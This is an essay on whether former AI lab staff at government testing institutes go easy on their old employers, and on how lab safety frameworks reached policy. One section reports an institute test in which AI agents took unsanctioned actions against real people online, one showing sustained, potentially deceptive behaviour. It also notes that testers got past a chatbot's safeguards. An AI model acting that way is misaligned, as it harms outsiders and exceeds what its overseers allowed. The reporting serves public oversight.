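Companies may gain from hiring a former official even if the official never did them a favour in office. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) looks at executives with a background at US financial regulators between 2001 and 2015. When a financial firm announced that it had hired one, its share price rose on average 0.6% more than its industry's, and 0.8% more if the hire was a board member or one of the top three executives.

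Companies that hire former officials gain knowledge of how government works. In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 firms. More than half the firms had someone who had worked at one of 187 federal agencies. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left an agency within the previous two years, which Emery and Faccio attribute to the appointee's knowledge. But after such appointments, the simpler contracts were also more likely to be renegotiated, which raised their cost to the government.

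The public can also gain. Audit firms that hire former inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which checks the work of American auditors, may get better at spotting their riskiest clients, according to George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024). But former inspectors who had joined KPMG also tipped the firm off about the board's inspection plans, according to the same article. A lab that hires someone from a testing institute might likewise learn how to make its models safer, which tests to prepare for, or both.

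### Personal ties

People usually gain contacts and expertise in the same job, which makes it difficult to measure the value of each separately. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) separates them by examining how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left the Senate. These lobbyists lost their contact but still knew as much about policy and procedure as before.

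LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue, an average of $177,000, when that senator left office. The drop was immediate, and it was larger if the senator had sat on powerful committees. Revenue hadn't recovered several years later.

*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) found that when politicians moved to different committees, lobbyists with ties to them began lobbying on the new committees' issues. A health lobbyist might take up defence, for example, because their contact now dealt with it. This is hard to explain if clients were paying mainly for knowledge of health policy. But Bertrand and colleagues also identified a group of experts whom even politicians from the opposing party listened to. Connections and expertise both mattered,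 although lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections.

These studies measure what lobbyists earn or work on, not whether a law changed. A client might overpay for a contact who achieves nothing, so the studies are better evidence that clients pay for access than that access changes policy.

Both studies also cover people who left government and were then paid to contact it. A researcher who moves from a lab to an institute is instead in the position of the senator whose former staff became lobbyists. The lobbyists' contacts were valuable only while the senator was in office, so a lab's tie to a former employee in government is probably worth much less once that person leaves.

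### Moves from a company into government

The closest parallel to a lab researcher who joins a government testing institute is an accountant who joins the SEC. The SEC's accountants review companies' financial statements, and most of them used to work at one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which also audit most listed companies. An SEC reviewer therefore often examines statements that a former employer has already approved.

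Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, used freedom of information requests to collect the career histories of more than 250 SEC accountants and studied over 19,000 reviews. To test the reviewers, they looked at financial statements that companies later had to correct. Review teams that included someone who had worked at the company's audit firm were about 30% less likely to catch the error.

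*The Accounting Review* has since accepted the paper, and the university's summary, McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, gives a wider gap. Teams with a connected reviewer flagged errors 16–19% of the time, compared with 32% for other teams. The connected teams asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong and pushed back less on the answers, and companies were less likely to correct the mistake.

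These reviewers had no obvious reason to be lenient, since they no longer worked for the audit firm and were checking its client rather than the firm itself. Toynbee suspects that the bias was subconscious. It was strongest in a reviewer's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded, and it was weaker in people who had worked somewhere else between the audit firm and the SEC. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, a 2026 McCombs School of Business piece by one of the researchers, interprets this as an old professional identity giving way to a new one.

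The SEC seems to have tried to keep new reviewers away from their old firms' clients, but only for a short time. New reviewers had a 3% chance of being assigned a client of their old firm in their first year and a 25% chance by their second. If AI evaluators behave like the SEC's accountants, the one-year federal impartiality rule is too short. It is also too narrow, because it covers only matters in which the old employer is a party.

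The study's results are evidence that reviewers have a blind spot about their own former firm, which an agency could partly correct for by giving those cases to someone else. They don't show that the SEC would do better without people from the industry. About three quarters of reviewers had a background at a Big Four firm, so many of the "unconnected" teams probably also included former auditors, but from other firms. A former Deloitte accountant may review KPMG's clients very well.

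Makkai and Braithwaite (*In and Out of the Revolving Door*) found three kinds of capture in the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and some were not tough. An inspector could show one kind without the others.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. For the other two kinds of capture, a past job in the industry made no difference, but hoping for a future one did. This suggests that people who look only at officials' CVs worry about the wrong group, since a career civil servant who wants to join the industry may sympathise with it more than someone who has just left it. However, the study measured inspectors' attitudes to enforcement, and a sympathetic inspector may still report every fault.

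Share prices show whether investors expect a company to benefit when one of its people enters government. In *The value of the revolving door*, Luechinger and Moser studied every Senate-confirmed appointment to the US Defense Department under six administrations. They compared the share prices of companies connected to the new appointees with the prices expected from the rest of the market. The shares rose by an average of 0.82% more than expected over one day, or about $82 million for a company worth $10 billion, and 0.84% more over two days.

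Luechinger and Moser also found no effect around placebo events. The effect was larger for top posts and for appointments that fewer people had expected, as it should be if the news itself moved the price. They concluded that conflicts of interest matter even in a country with strong institutions. However, a share price reflects what investors believe. Investors may have expected favours, but they may also have expected the appointee to push for a bigger defence budget, which would help the whole industry.

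A company's share price moves less on the day of an appointment if investors already expected it. If they think an executive has an 80% chance of a cabinet post, the announcement adds only the last fifth of the appointment's value. To account for this, Koch, Luechinger and Moser combined share prices with betting odds on the first Trump cabinet and on Biden's in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (2024). Share prices rose strongly for companies whose executives or directors were nominated and fell modestly for the runners-up's companies. The earlier estimates are therefore probably too low, at least for the most prominent posts.

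The benefit is less clear over longer periods. *Does the revolving door swing both ways?* (Houston and Ferris, 2015) found that American companies that hired former politicians outperformed the market in the long term, while companies whose managers went into politics did not. The studies cover different people, so both may be right. But investors could also overestimate how much a former manager will do for the company, particularly if a new official has to sell shares, stay out of some decisions and answer to a different boss.

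### Shared outlook

The idea of cultural capture comes mainly from James Kwak. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), he argued that banks got friendly rules before the 2008 crisis partly by persuading regulators that deregulation was good for the public.

He described several ways this could happen, summarised in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on business and politics. Regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people whose status they admire, and people they know socially. A regulator who has the same degree as a banker and sees him at the school gate may find his arguments more reasonable than equally good ones from a consumer group.

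Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the difficult part of proving cultural capture was telling it apart from "plain old ideology". A regulator who favours light rules may have absorbed that view from bankers or may have held it since university. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause. Data on things such as where regulators' children go to school are also hard to find.

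Researchers have since tried to measure parts of the idea. In *Beyond the revolving door*, Young, Marple and Heilman used network analysis to estimate the social distance between financial firms and the SEC. An article in ProMarket looked at moves between the SEC's enforcement division and law practices that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, where lawyers do similar work. None of the SEC lawyers the author identified in 2015 left for that kind of practice, and only five of those identified in 2019 had come from it. The author suggests that this could be a sign of cultural capture, but pay, or which employers recruit former officials, could also explain it.

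Cox and Thomas (2019) argued in *Revolving Elites* that research on the SEC had focused on the wrong people. They found the evidence on ordinary enforcement staff inconclusive and looked instead at the heads of the SEC's divisions, who could bring the industry's biases with them. Kubic and colleagues did find a bias among the staff who do the daily work, which suggests that both levels matter.

Their SEC study is probably the closest anyone has come to testing cultural capture, although they don't describe it that way. It rules out the obvious material motives, and the bias faded as people spent time in a new institution, as one would expect if it came from habit and identity. But the study can't separate habit from friendship. A reviewer might go easy on a former employer's client because the audit looked normal, or because the reviewer knew and trusted the people who did it. The study also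 can't detect the wider bias Kwak had in mind, which every former auditor would share, because the teams it compares are full of former auditors.

### What could carry over to a small testing institute

UK AISI and CAISI have no regulatory powers, so their staff have fewer favors to offer companies than staff at the patent office or the SEC. A researcher could still soften a report on a model to please a lab, but colleagues would probably have to agree to it. Patent examiners had more freedom because they made decisions alone and their supervisors barely checked those decisions.

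The patent result might still apply, but it would be hard to detect. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare firms that hired an examiner with hundreds that didn't. There are only a few frontier labs, and an institute researcher could reasonably hope to work for any of them. If that hope made researchers lenient, it would probably make them lenient towards every lab, so comparing the labs wouldn't reveal it.

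The incentive that seems to have motivated SEC lawyers fits AI testing better. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards has demonstrated a skill that labs pay for, and has given the lab a fault to fix. Hope of a job could therefore make testers more thorough. It would do less to encourage conclusions that a lab doesn't want, such as advice to a minister to delay a release. A tester who hoped to be hired might look hard for technical faults but say little about what the government should do about them.

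The banking research suggests another possible bias. If labs value experience of government testing, institute staff have an interest in more testing and more complicated tests, which labs might not want.

The stock market results are harder to apply. The Defense Department buys weapons and services from the companies its appointees come from, so investors have reason to expect a gain, while CAISI has no large contracts to give out. The stock results might be more relevant to an appointee in the White House or the Pentagon than to a researcher who tests models.

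The study of SEC accountants is the most relevant. Like AI evaluators, the accountants do technical reviews in small teams, rely heavily on the company's answers to their questions, and often come from the few firms whose work they check. The bias took years to fade, and many lab alumni may leave government sooner than that, as Geoffrey Irving did. The finding that time spent elsewhere weakens the bias is reassuring about Paul Christiano, who spent years away from OpenAI, but less so about someone who came straight from a lab.

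Lab alumni may also feel differently about their former employers than accountants do. Most people who leave Deloitte for the SEC probably have no quarrel with Deloitte, but some researchers left a lab because they thought it was reckless. Those researchers might judge their old lab more harshly than a stranger would, which would also be a bias.

Repeating the accounting study for AI institutes would require a list of serious faults found in models after an institute had examined them, and the names and careers of the examiners. Such a list exists in accounting because companies must publish corrections to their accounts. Labs have no equivalent duty to publish every fault they find, and the institutes don't name the staff who worked on each test.

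## Does an institute staffed by former lab researchers go easier on the labs?

UK AISI has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI while a former OpenAI employee was its chief technology officer. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that former lab staff protect their old employers, because the institutes keep many of their results confidential and nobody seems to have compared how they treat different labs.

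An institute could go easy on a lab by testing its models less thoroughly, describing faults in softer words, publishing late or not at all, or giving ministers advice that suits the lab. Outsiders can check little beyond the wording and timing of what the institute publishes.

### Why critics expect leniency

The most detailed research on how AI companies influence American policy rests on interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 of them in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They approached no one who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of ways that industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The channels that came up most often were:

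| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and meet policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
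| Status | Officials defer to people they regard as more expert or important | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists | 7 |

Fewer interviewees picked out the revolving door than any of these, and they disagreed about it. Some didn't think it was a major issue yet, while others expected it to become one when the US had AI rules to enforce. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that few credible experts on AI policy are independent of the industry and would turn down a job in it after leaving government.

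Most of their examples were of officials who had gone to work for companies. But a former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. Industry pays for some of the technical people brought in. A critic could call that capture, but people who understand a technology may also be right to reject a rule that wouldn't work.

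Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a mild report on a model that deserved one isn't capture, even if former lab staff wrote it. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured, and none suggested that officials had come to identify with the AI industry as James Kwak thought bank regulators had with banks.

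These interviews provide very little evidence about the testing institutes themselves. At the time, the American institute was about three months old and Paul Christiano had not yet joined it. Only one interview was with a British expert. Wei and colleagues also warn that their sample wasn't random and that the pattern of influence may change as governments pass rules.

Later in 2024, Araujo and colleagues wrote about the institutes directly. They reported a worry that close relations between officials and leading companies would distort oversight, particularly because the voluntary commitments behind that oversight had come from the companies. They suggested that the institutes prioritize transparency. Their warning applies regardless of where the institutes' staff used to work.

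*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on designing incentives for private AI regulators, argues that people qualified to work in an industry often have the right skills and contacts for a job at its regulator, and that this can lead to "group-think about what the risks are". The paper does not model or test this concern.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 cases of corporate capture in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It sorts them into 27 patterns. The most common cases involved claims that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed or unlawful conduct under antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Its revolving-door cases concern policymakers who leave for AI companies, not lab researchers who join government. Because the paper counts only cases that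 journalists reported, it also can't show how often officials resisted.

Another complaint is that the testing is voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) fails the labs' voluntary commitments on four of its six measures, partly because labs don't have to justify their safety decisions to anyone. It also claimed, in April, that no institution could compel a lab to change, delay or withdraw a model. That was out of date by June, when American export controls forced Anthropic to stop offering two models to foreign users, but UK AISI still has no such power. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

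### Findings that embarrassed the labs

In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet during one of its own cyber security tests. It had run the test 122 times with several models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

AISI named both models and gave the split between them, where a timid institute could have published only the total. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, it also called one sequence involving Mythos the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The runs ended on 28 July, and the report was out by 5 August, when the software developer Willison (2026) blogged about it.

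AISI did soften the message. It said readers should interpret the incident "with caution and nuance" and that it knew of no real-world harm, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. This wording could protect Anthropic, but AISI had at least as much reason to protect itself, since the incident happened under its supervision. The wording was also partly fair, because neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

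Anthropic came off worst, which could suggest favouritism, since the institute's senior lab alumni had mostly come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A simpler explanation is that Mythos 5 behaved worse, and a biased institute would have had little reason to mention OpenAI's two. The published totals don't show how the 122 runs were divided among the seven models, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for each lab.

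In May 2026 the institute also told the press that it had gotten past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Jade Leung, who had previously worked at OpenAI, was still the institute's chief technology officer at the time.

Most findings reach the public in a less pointed form. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, citing the annual report of the department that housed it. That total shows that the testers are finding faults, but not whose models had them, how serious they were, or whether the labs fixed them in time.

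Labs sometimes get to describe their own security flaws to the public. In a 2025 notice about security problems that CAISI and UK AISI had found at OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST praised the "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' blogs for details. Keeping a flaw quiet until the company has fixed it makes sense, since an early announcement would help attackers. But a reader of the notice would learn mainly that the companies had become safer. CAISI was under instructions to support American developers, so one would expect this tone from it whoever its staff were.

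CAISI has since stopped publishing some of its safety findings, though nobody known to have worked at a frontier lab has run it, apart from Collin Burns for a few days at most. The British institute had more lab alumni near the top and published more. Two institutes are too few to prove anything, and they differ in budget and politics as well as staff, but if lab alumni were the main reason institutes withhold findings, one would expect the British institute to have published less than CAISI.

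### Do some labs get better treatment?

If alumni favoured their old employers, the labs with the most alumni in an institute might get earlier tests, softer reports or later publication. I have found no study that compares the labs in this way, and there is too little public information to do it properly.

There is more evidence on access than on any other part of this question. The table covers UK AISI's access to several recent models, drawing on ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, The Indian Express, and *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

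| Model | Lab | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, first version | Anthropic | Early access |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested it before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | White House reportedly asked the company to wait for US tests |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Same reported request |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Testing it by October 2026 |

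OpenAI and Google, the two labs with the best-known alumni at the institute, seem to have treated it slightly better than Anthropic did. But the table doesn't show how the institute treated the labs. According to the institute, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the US, and British officials told the Financial Times that this pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The White House's request later in September applied to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

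Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than a month after the institute published its findings about Mythos 5. ITPro reports that it was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. The company's restriction covered every other country too, and by October the institute was testing the latest models again, which suggests the restriction was not a punishment. Even so, the timing might lead a tester to conclude that a harsh report is risky.

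There is even less to compare in wording and publication dates. The August report covered two labs in one document, with the same request for caution. The AI Security Institute recently expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving came to the institute from DeepMind. But DeepMind is based in London, so it would be an obvious partner for a British institute anyway.

The best way to settle the question would be an experiment inside an institute. For each new model, managers would give two teams the same time and access. Only one team would include a former employee of the lab that built the model. Each team would write a report, and outside readers who didn't know which team had written it would rate how serious it made the model's faults sound.

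Such an experiment would need to measure the faults staff find separately from how they describe them. A former OpenAI researcher might find more problems in an OpenAI model because they know where to look, but describe them more gently. That person would look tough if the experiment only counted faults and soft if it only rated the wording. With only a few labs and a handful of major models a year, a reliable answer would also take several years.

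An outside researcher could try a weaker version by recording when the institute got access to each model, when the lab released it, when the institute published its report and how severe the report was. They could then look for changes when a lab's alumni joined or left the institute. Leung's departure as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 might have been a useful case, but the White House had interfered with the institute's access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that month.

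### Staff background or dependence on access

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators for AI, lists overlapping professional networks and dependence on industry's information as separate routes to regulatory capture. They need different remedies. If staff are loyal to a former employer, the institute can give the work to someone else. But if it goes easy on a lab because the lab could refuse it access to its next model, only a legal right of access, or something close to it, will help.

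The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Situation | If staff background causes mildness | If dependence on access causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute tests a freely downloadable model from a tester's old lab | Mild report | No reason for a mild report |
| It tests an unreleased model from a lab with no alumni there | No reason for a mild report | Mild report |
| The lab's alumni leave the institute | Reports become harsher | No change |
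| Parliament gives the institute a right to test models | No change | Reports become harsher |

The institute already tests some models that anyone can download. In one comparison, it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But both are Chinese, and no senior member of the institute is known to have worked for their developers, so neither staff ties nor the need for access would give it a reason to be lenient. Open models from Google or OpenAI would be a better test of the effect of staff ties, because the institute has former staff of both labs but can download the models without either company's permission.

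The limited evidence suggests that any leniency comes more from the institute's dependence on the labs than from its staff's past jobs there. After reports in September that the labs would withhold their new models, the institute's spokesperson told ITPro that it "continues to work closely with" the American government and the leading labs, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. In a letter to a parliamentary committee about Mythos 5.1, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, stressed that his staff talked to Anthropic daily. He has never worked at a lab, and a civil servant with no personal ties to the industry would probably have written much the same letter. Ministers were also anxious not to offend Washington, which is another reason for the soft tone.

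The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was fairly open about the weakness of Britain's position. Asked in October about continued access, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

If the institute fell out with the labs, it could lose its access to unreleased models. It would then run fewer tests, and it could also start to lose staff, because that access helps it recruit.

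The two explanations may also overlap. A lab could be more willing to share an unreleased model with a team whose leaders it knows and trusts. Hiring alumni would then help the institute get access, and the fear of losing that access would make it go easier on the lab. I don't know of any direct evidence for this, but if it were true, replacing the alumni would remove one reason for the institute to go easy on labs and leave it with fewer models to test.

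The institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to a Mint columnist, which makes the subject harder to study. The columnist writes that in private they talk about their worries over new AI systems, and that many want governments to intervene more. This is one columnist's account and names nobody. If it is accurate, it weakens the idea that industry has given the staff a relaxed view of AI's risks. The agreements would also make it hard for a tester who thought a manager had toned down a report to tell the public.

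### Who else could have done the testing?

Critics of hiring from the labs have to explain who should do the work instead. Few people outside the labs knew how to test a frontier model in 2023, so a government that refused to hire from the labs would probably have had to start later or rely on the labs' own tests.

Hiring academics, as the taskforce did for some of its first posts, does not necessarily avoid ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces a 2020 analysis in which a large majority of the computer science faculty studied had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a group of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share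 had. Academics also often lack the computing power to study the largest models without a company's help.

Nonprofits draw on the same pool. Christiano's centre, from which METR grew, is one example.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a system of private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, with deep, secure access to the labs' confidential information, so that the public doesn't have to rely on companies "grading their own homework" or on governments having enough expertise. Auditors would add capacity, but a lab that pays its auditor would have more direct influence over it than over a public institute. *Regulatory Markets* concedes that private regulators seeking business from AI companies might help them cheat. *Both eyes open* argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single public one, but this would run into the original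 problem of a shortage of qualified people.

Intelligence agencies have staff who understand cyber attacks and have no career in the AI industry to protect. UK AISI has hired from these agencies, and GCHQ lent it a director. Such staff would be less help with questions such as whether a model might evade human control, which few people outside the labs had worked on in 2023.

The strongest reply to the capacity argument is that talented newcomers can learn. Xander Davies, who leads the team that got past OpenAI's safeguards, had never worked at a lab. The institute's growth since 2023 further weakens the capacity argument, which applies more to the few senior people who decide what to test than to those who run the tests.

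Bringing expertise into government may even reduce industry's influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that policymakers who know they lack expertise go to the dominant technology companies for it, and that those companies are "not disinterested". A minister who can ask a former lab researcher working in government has less need to ask the lab's lobbyist. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical capacity in government, including full funding for NIST, as a defence against capture. They accept that any limits on the revolving door must still let government build that capacity.

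*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured the evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 American government documents about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. So outside expertise is plentiful in the open part of policymaking but scarce in the closed part, where the institutes' lab alumni work and officials need someone who can examine an unreleased model.

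The need for skilled staff justifies hiring from the labs, but people shouldn't test their former employer's models unchecked. Even a tester with the blind spot that researchers found in the SEC's accountants will catch faults that nobody would have caught otherwise. In an institute the size of UK AISI, managers can usually add someone who hasn't worked at the lab to the team and give them a say in the report's conclusions. CAISI has a small fraction of UK AISI's funding, so it is less able to do this.

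## Do a lab's ideas reach government through its former staff?

Some of the AI industry's ideas have reached governments, but there is rarely evidence that former lab employees took them there. Frontier safety frameworks are the best test case. Anthropic adopted one of the first in September 2023 as a voluntary policy, and within about two years the European Union and California had written versions of the idea into their rules. Former lab staff were involved at several points in that process, usually as advisers on a document that other people had started.

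### What it takes to trace an idea

Four kinds of evidence would show that a person carried an idea from a lab into government. Dated documents would have to show that the lab had the idea first. The person would need to have held a post from which they could influence the government's version while officials were still writing it. There should be some record that they did, such as a credit in the document or their own account of the work. The other ways officials could have got the idea would have to look unlikely.

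The last condition is the hardest to meet, because officials also read published papers, hear from company lobbyists and take advice from nonprofits. In a field as small as AI policy, the same people often fill several of these roles. Jess Whittlestone, for example, is head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI features two 2023 papers, one on regulating frontier AI and one on testing models for extreme risks. Jade Leung co-wrote both while working at OpenAI. A British official who took up an idea from those papers later that year could have got it from Leung in person, from Whittlestone, or from reading the papers.

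Odd details that appear in both a lab's work and a government's are better evidence of the lab's influence than broad ideas are. Two governments could easily decide independently to test models before release. But if an official paper repeated a lab's unusual threshold, or one of its mistakes, copying would be the likely explanation.

### Paul Christiano and the first frameworks

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is the fullest early account of the idea. METR was then called ARC Evals and was the evaluations team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. A developer with a responsible scaling policy decides in advance which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, and agrees to stop improving its models if their abilities go beyond what those protections can handle.

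Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would need safeguards that reliably kept users from getting this help, and security good enough to keep anyone from stealing the model. It could not deploy the model without the safeguards, even to its own staff, and if its security fell short, it would have to avoid building more models with the same ability until that security improved.

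METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. He had worked at OpenAI, but he left in 2021 and did this work at a nonprofit. OpenAI didn't publish its own framework until December 2023. He may have begun thinking about the problem at OpenAI, but METR doesn't trace the idea to the company in its account.

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page came out, but in its announcement it credited ARC Evals with originating the broader approach. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and also of proposals from the British, European and American governments. The nonprofit and the company had a personal connection, however. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, for help with framing and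 language.

Part of the idea originally came from government. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous biological materials. The measures Anthropic set for its models at the time also overlapped heavily with commitments that it and other companies had made to the White House that July.

ARC Evals hoped that regulators would learn from these policies, though it didn't design them for policymakers or want them to replace regulation. It expected staff who had run such policies inside companies to become valuable to governments, which would then have "people to hire". That forecast doesn't fit the British institute's two best-known recruits very well. Leung left OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind before either company had published a full framework. They may have seen early drafts, but they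 had not spent years running a framework.

### The British request before Bletchley

British ministers took up the idea almost at once. A footnote on METR's page cites a speech by Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator that both discuss responsible scaling. METR published the page on 26 September 2023 and edited it a month later, so we can't tell from the footnote exactly when each politician first used the term. The footnote is attached to a sentence about METR "consulting with several parties", which suggests that ARC Evals may have advised them directly.

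Donelan asked the leading AI companies for their safety policies that same September, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling". On 27 October the government published links to replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Alongside the replies, UK officials published their own guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Six of its nine areas matched the White House commitments from July. The additions included responsible capability scaling, under which officials set out seven practices. The table compares the British version with the two that came out a month earlier.

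| | ARC Evals, September 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | UK government, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Specific dangerous capabilities | Capabilities that could cause a catastrophe | Risk thresholds, for harms that include fraud |
| When to stop | Pause further improvements until protections catch up | Pause scaling or delay release | Prepare to pause training or reduce access |
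| Who checks | Outsiders can verify and criticise | The board approves changes, after consulting a trust | Outsiders verify, and the company informs the authorities |

British officials didn't simply copy either document. Anthropic's policy covered only catastrophes, described as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the British thresholds could cover ordinary crime. Officials also wanted companies to tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold and again before releasing it, which a lab would have had little reason to suggest. But the British wording on pauses was weaker than Anthropic's. Officials asked companies to prepare for a pause and said they were not mandating any of it.

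The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is among the most pessimistic about AI, reviewed the British government's requests and the companies' replies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI called most of the requests "fine", though it found a demand for independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". It thought none of the companies' policies came close to adequate. If MIRI is right, the government was already asking for more than the labs were doing, so it doesn't seem to have absorbed the labs' outlook.

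Christiano is the person who most plausibly brought the idea into the British government. The Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's forerunner, announced its expert advisory board on 7 September 2023, and Computer Weekly lists him among the board's new members. He had helped invent the idea, and he held an official post in the month ministers adopted it.

Little is recorded about what he did in that post. He was one of eight experts who reviewed a different paper for the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, in which officials noted that the reviewers "only provided comments". In the guide to good practice, officials gave general credit to research institutes, universities, companies and civil society. He may have explained the idea to Donelan in person, or her officials may have read about it.

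Ideas also reached government by routes other than former staff. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has written that it contributed to the guide and reviewed parts of it. Anthropic made its case directly in a letter of 5 October, which it later published as *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. In the part about scaling, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. Leung seems to have joined the government that October, after Donelan had sent her request, and Irving was still at DeepMind.

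So the British case fails the test on two counts, because nobody has shown what Christiano contributed and ideas were also reaching the government by other routes. Even if he did persuade the minister, he would have been passing on a nonprofit's idea, two years after leaving his lab.

### Irving and the Seoul commitments

Irving's part in the next step is better documented, though only by his own account. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit in France, to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Irving had started at the institute in April. In *Reflections on AISI* he recalls that in his first few days, colleagues wanted his input on the wording "to ensure all the technical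 details were right". He also went to Seoul as part of the British delegation.

This meets the test's requirements for a post and a record, but it doesn't show that he brought the idea. Officials who want someone to check technical details generally have a draft already, and the main elements of the commitments were in the British guide from the previous October. He could have affected the precision of the text, which matters in a commitment about thresholds because no model is ever found to have crossed a vague one. But he doesn't say what he changed.

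The labs also had a more direct way to influence the text, because it needed their signatures and they could refuse a version they didn't like. Google DeepMind, Irving's former employer, signed it and had published its own framework a few days before the summit. A lab that takes part in the negotiation itself has little need for a former employee to represent its views.

The commitments moved the idea from government back to industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had none of this kind, but all three had published one by the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Governments had got these less enthusiastic companies to promise what a few safety-minded competitors had adopted voluntarily. Anthropic had hoped its policy would spread this way, which it called a "race to the top", and a year later its *Responsible Scaling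 Policy* (2024) made being "exportable" one of the company's principles for managing risk.

### Law in Europe and California

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. In the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to write a "Safety and Security Framework", sort risks into tiers, and hold back a model whose risks they can't make acceptable. This keeps the basic logic of the 2023 policies, including the commitment to halt, which Anthropic weakened in its own policy in 2026.

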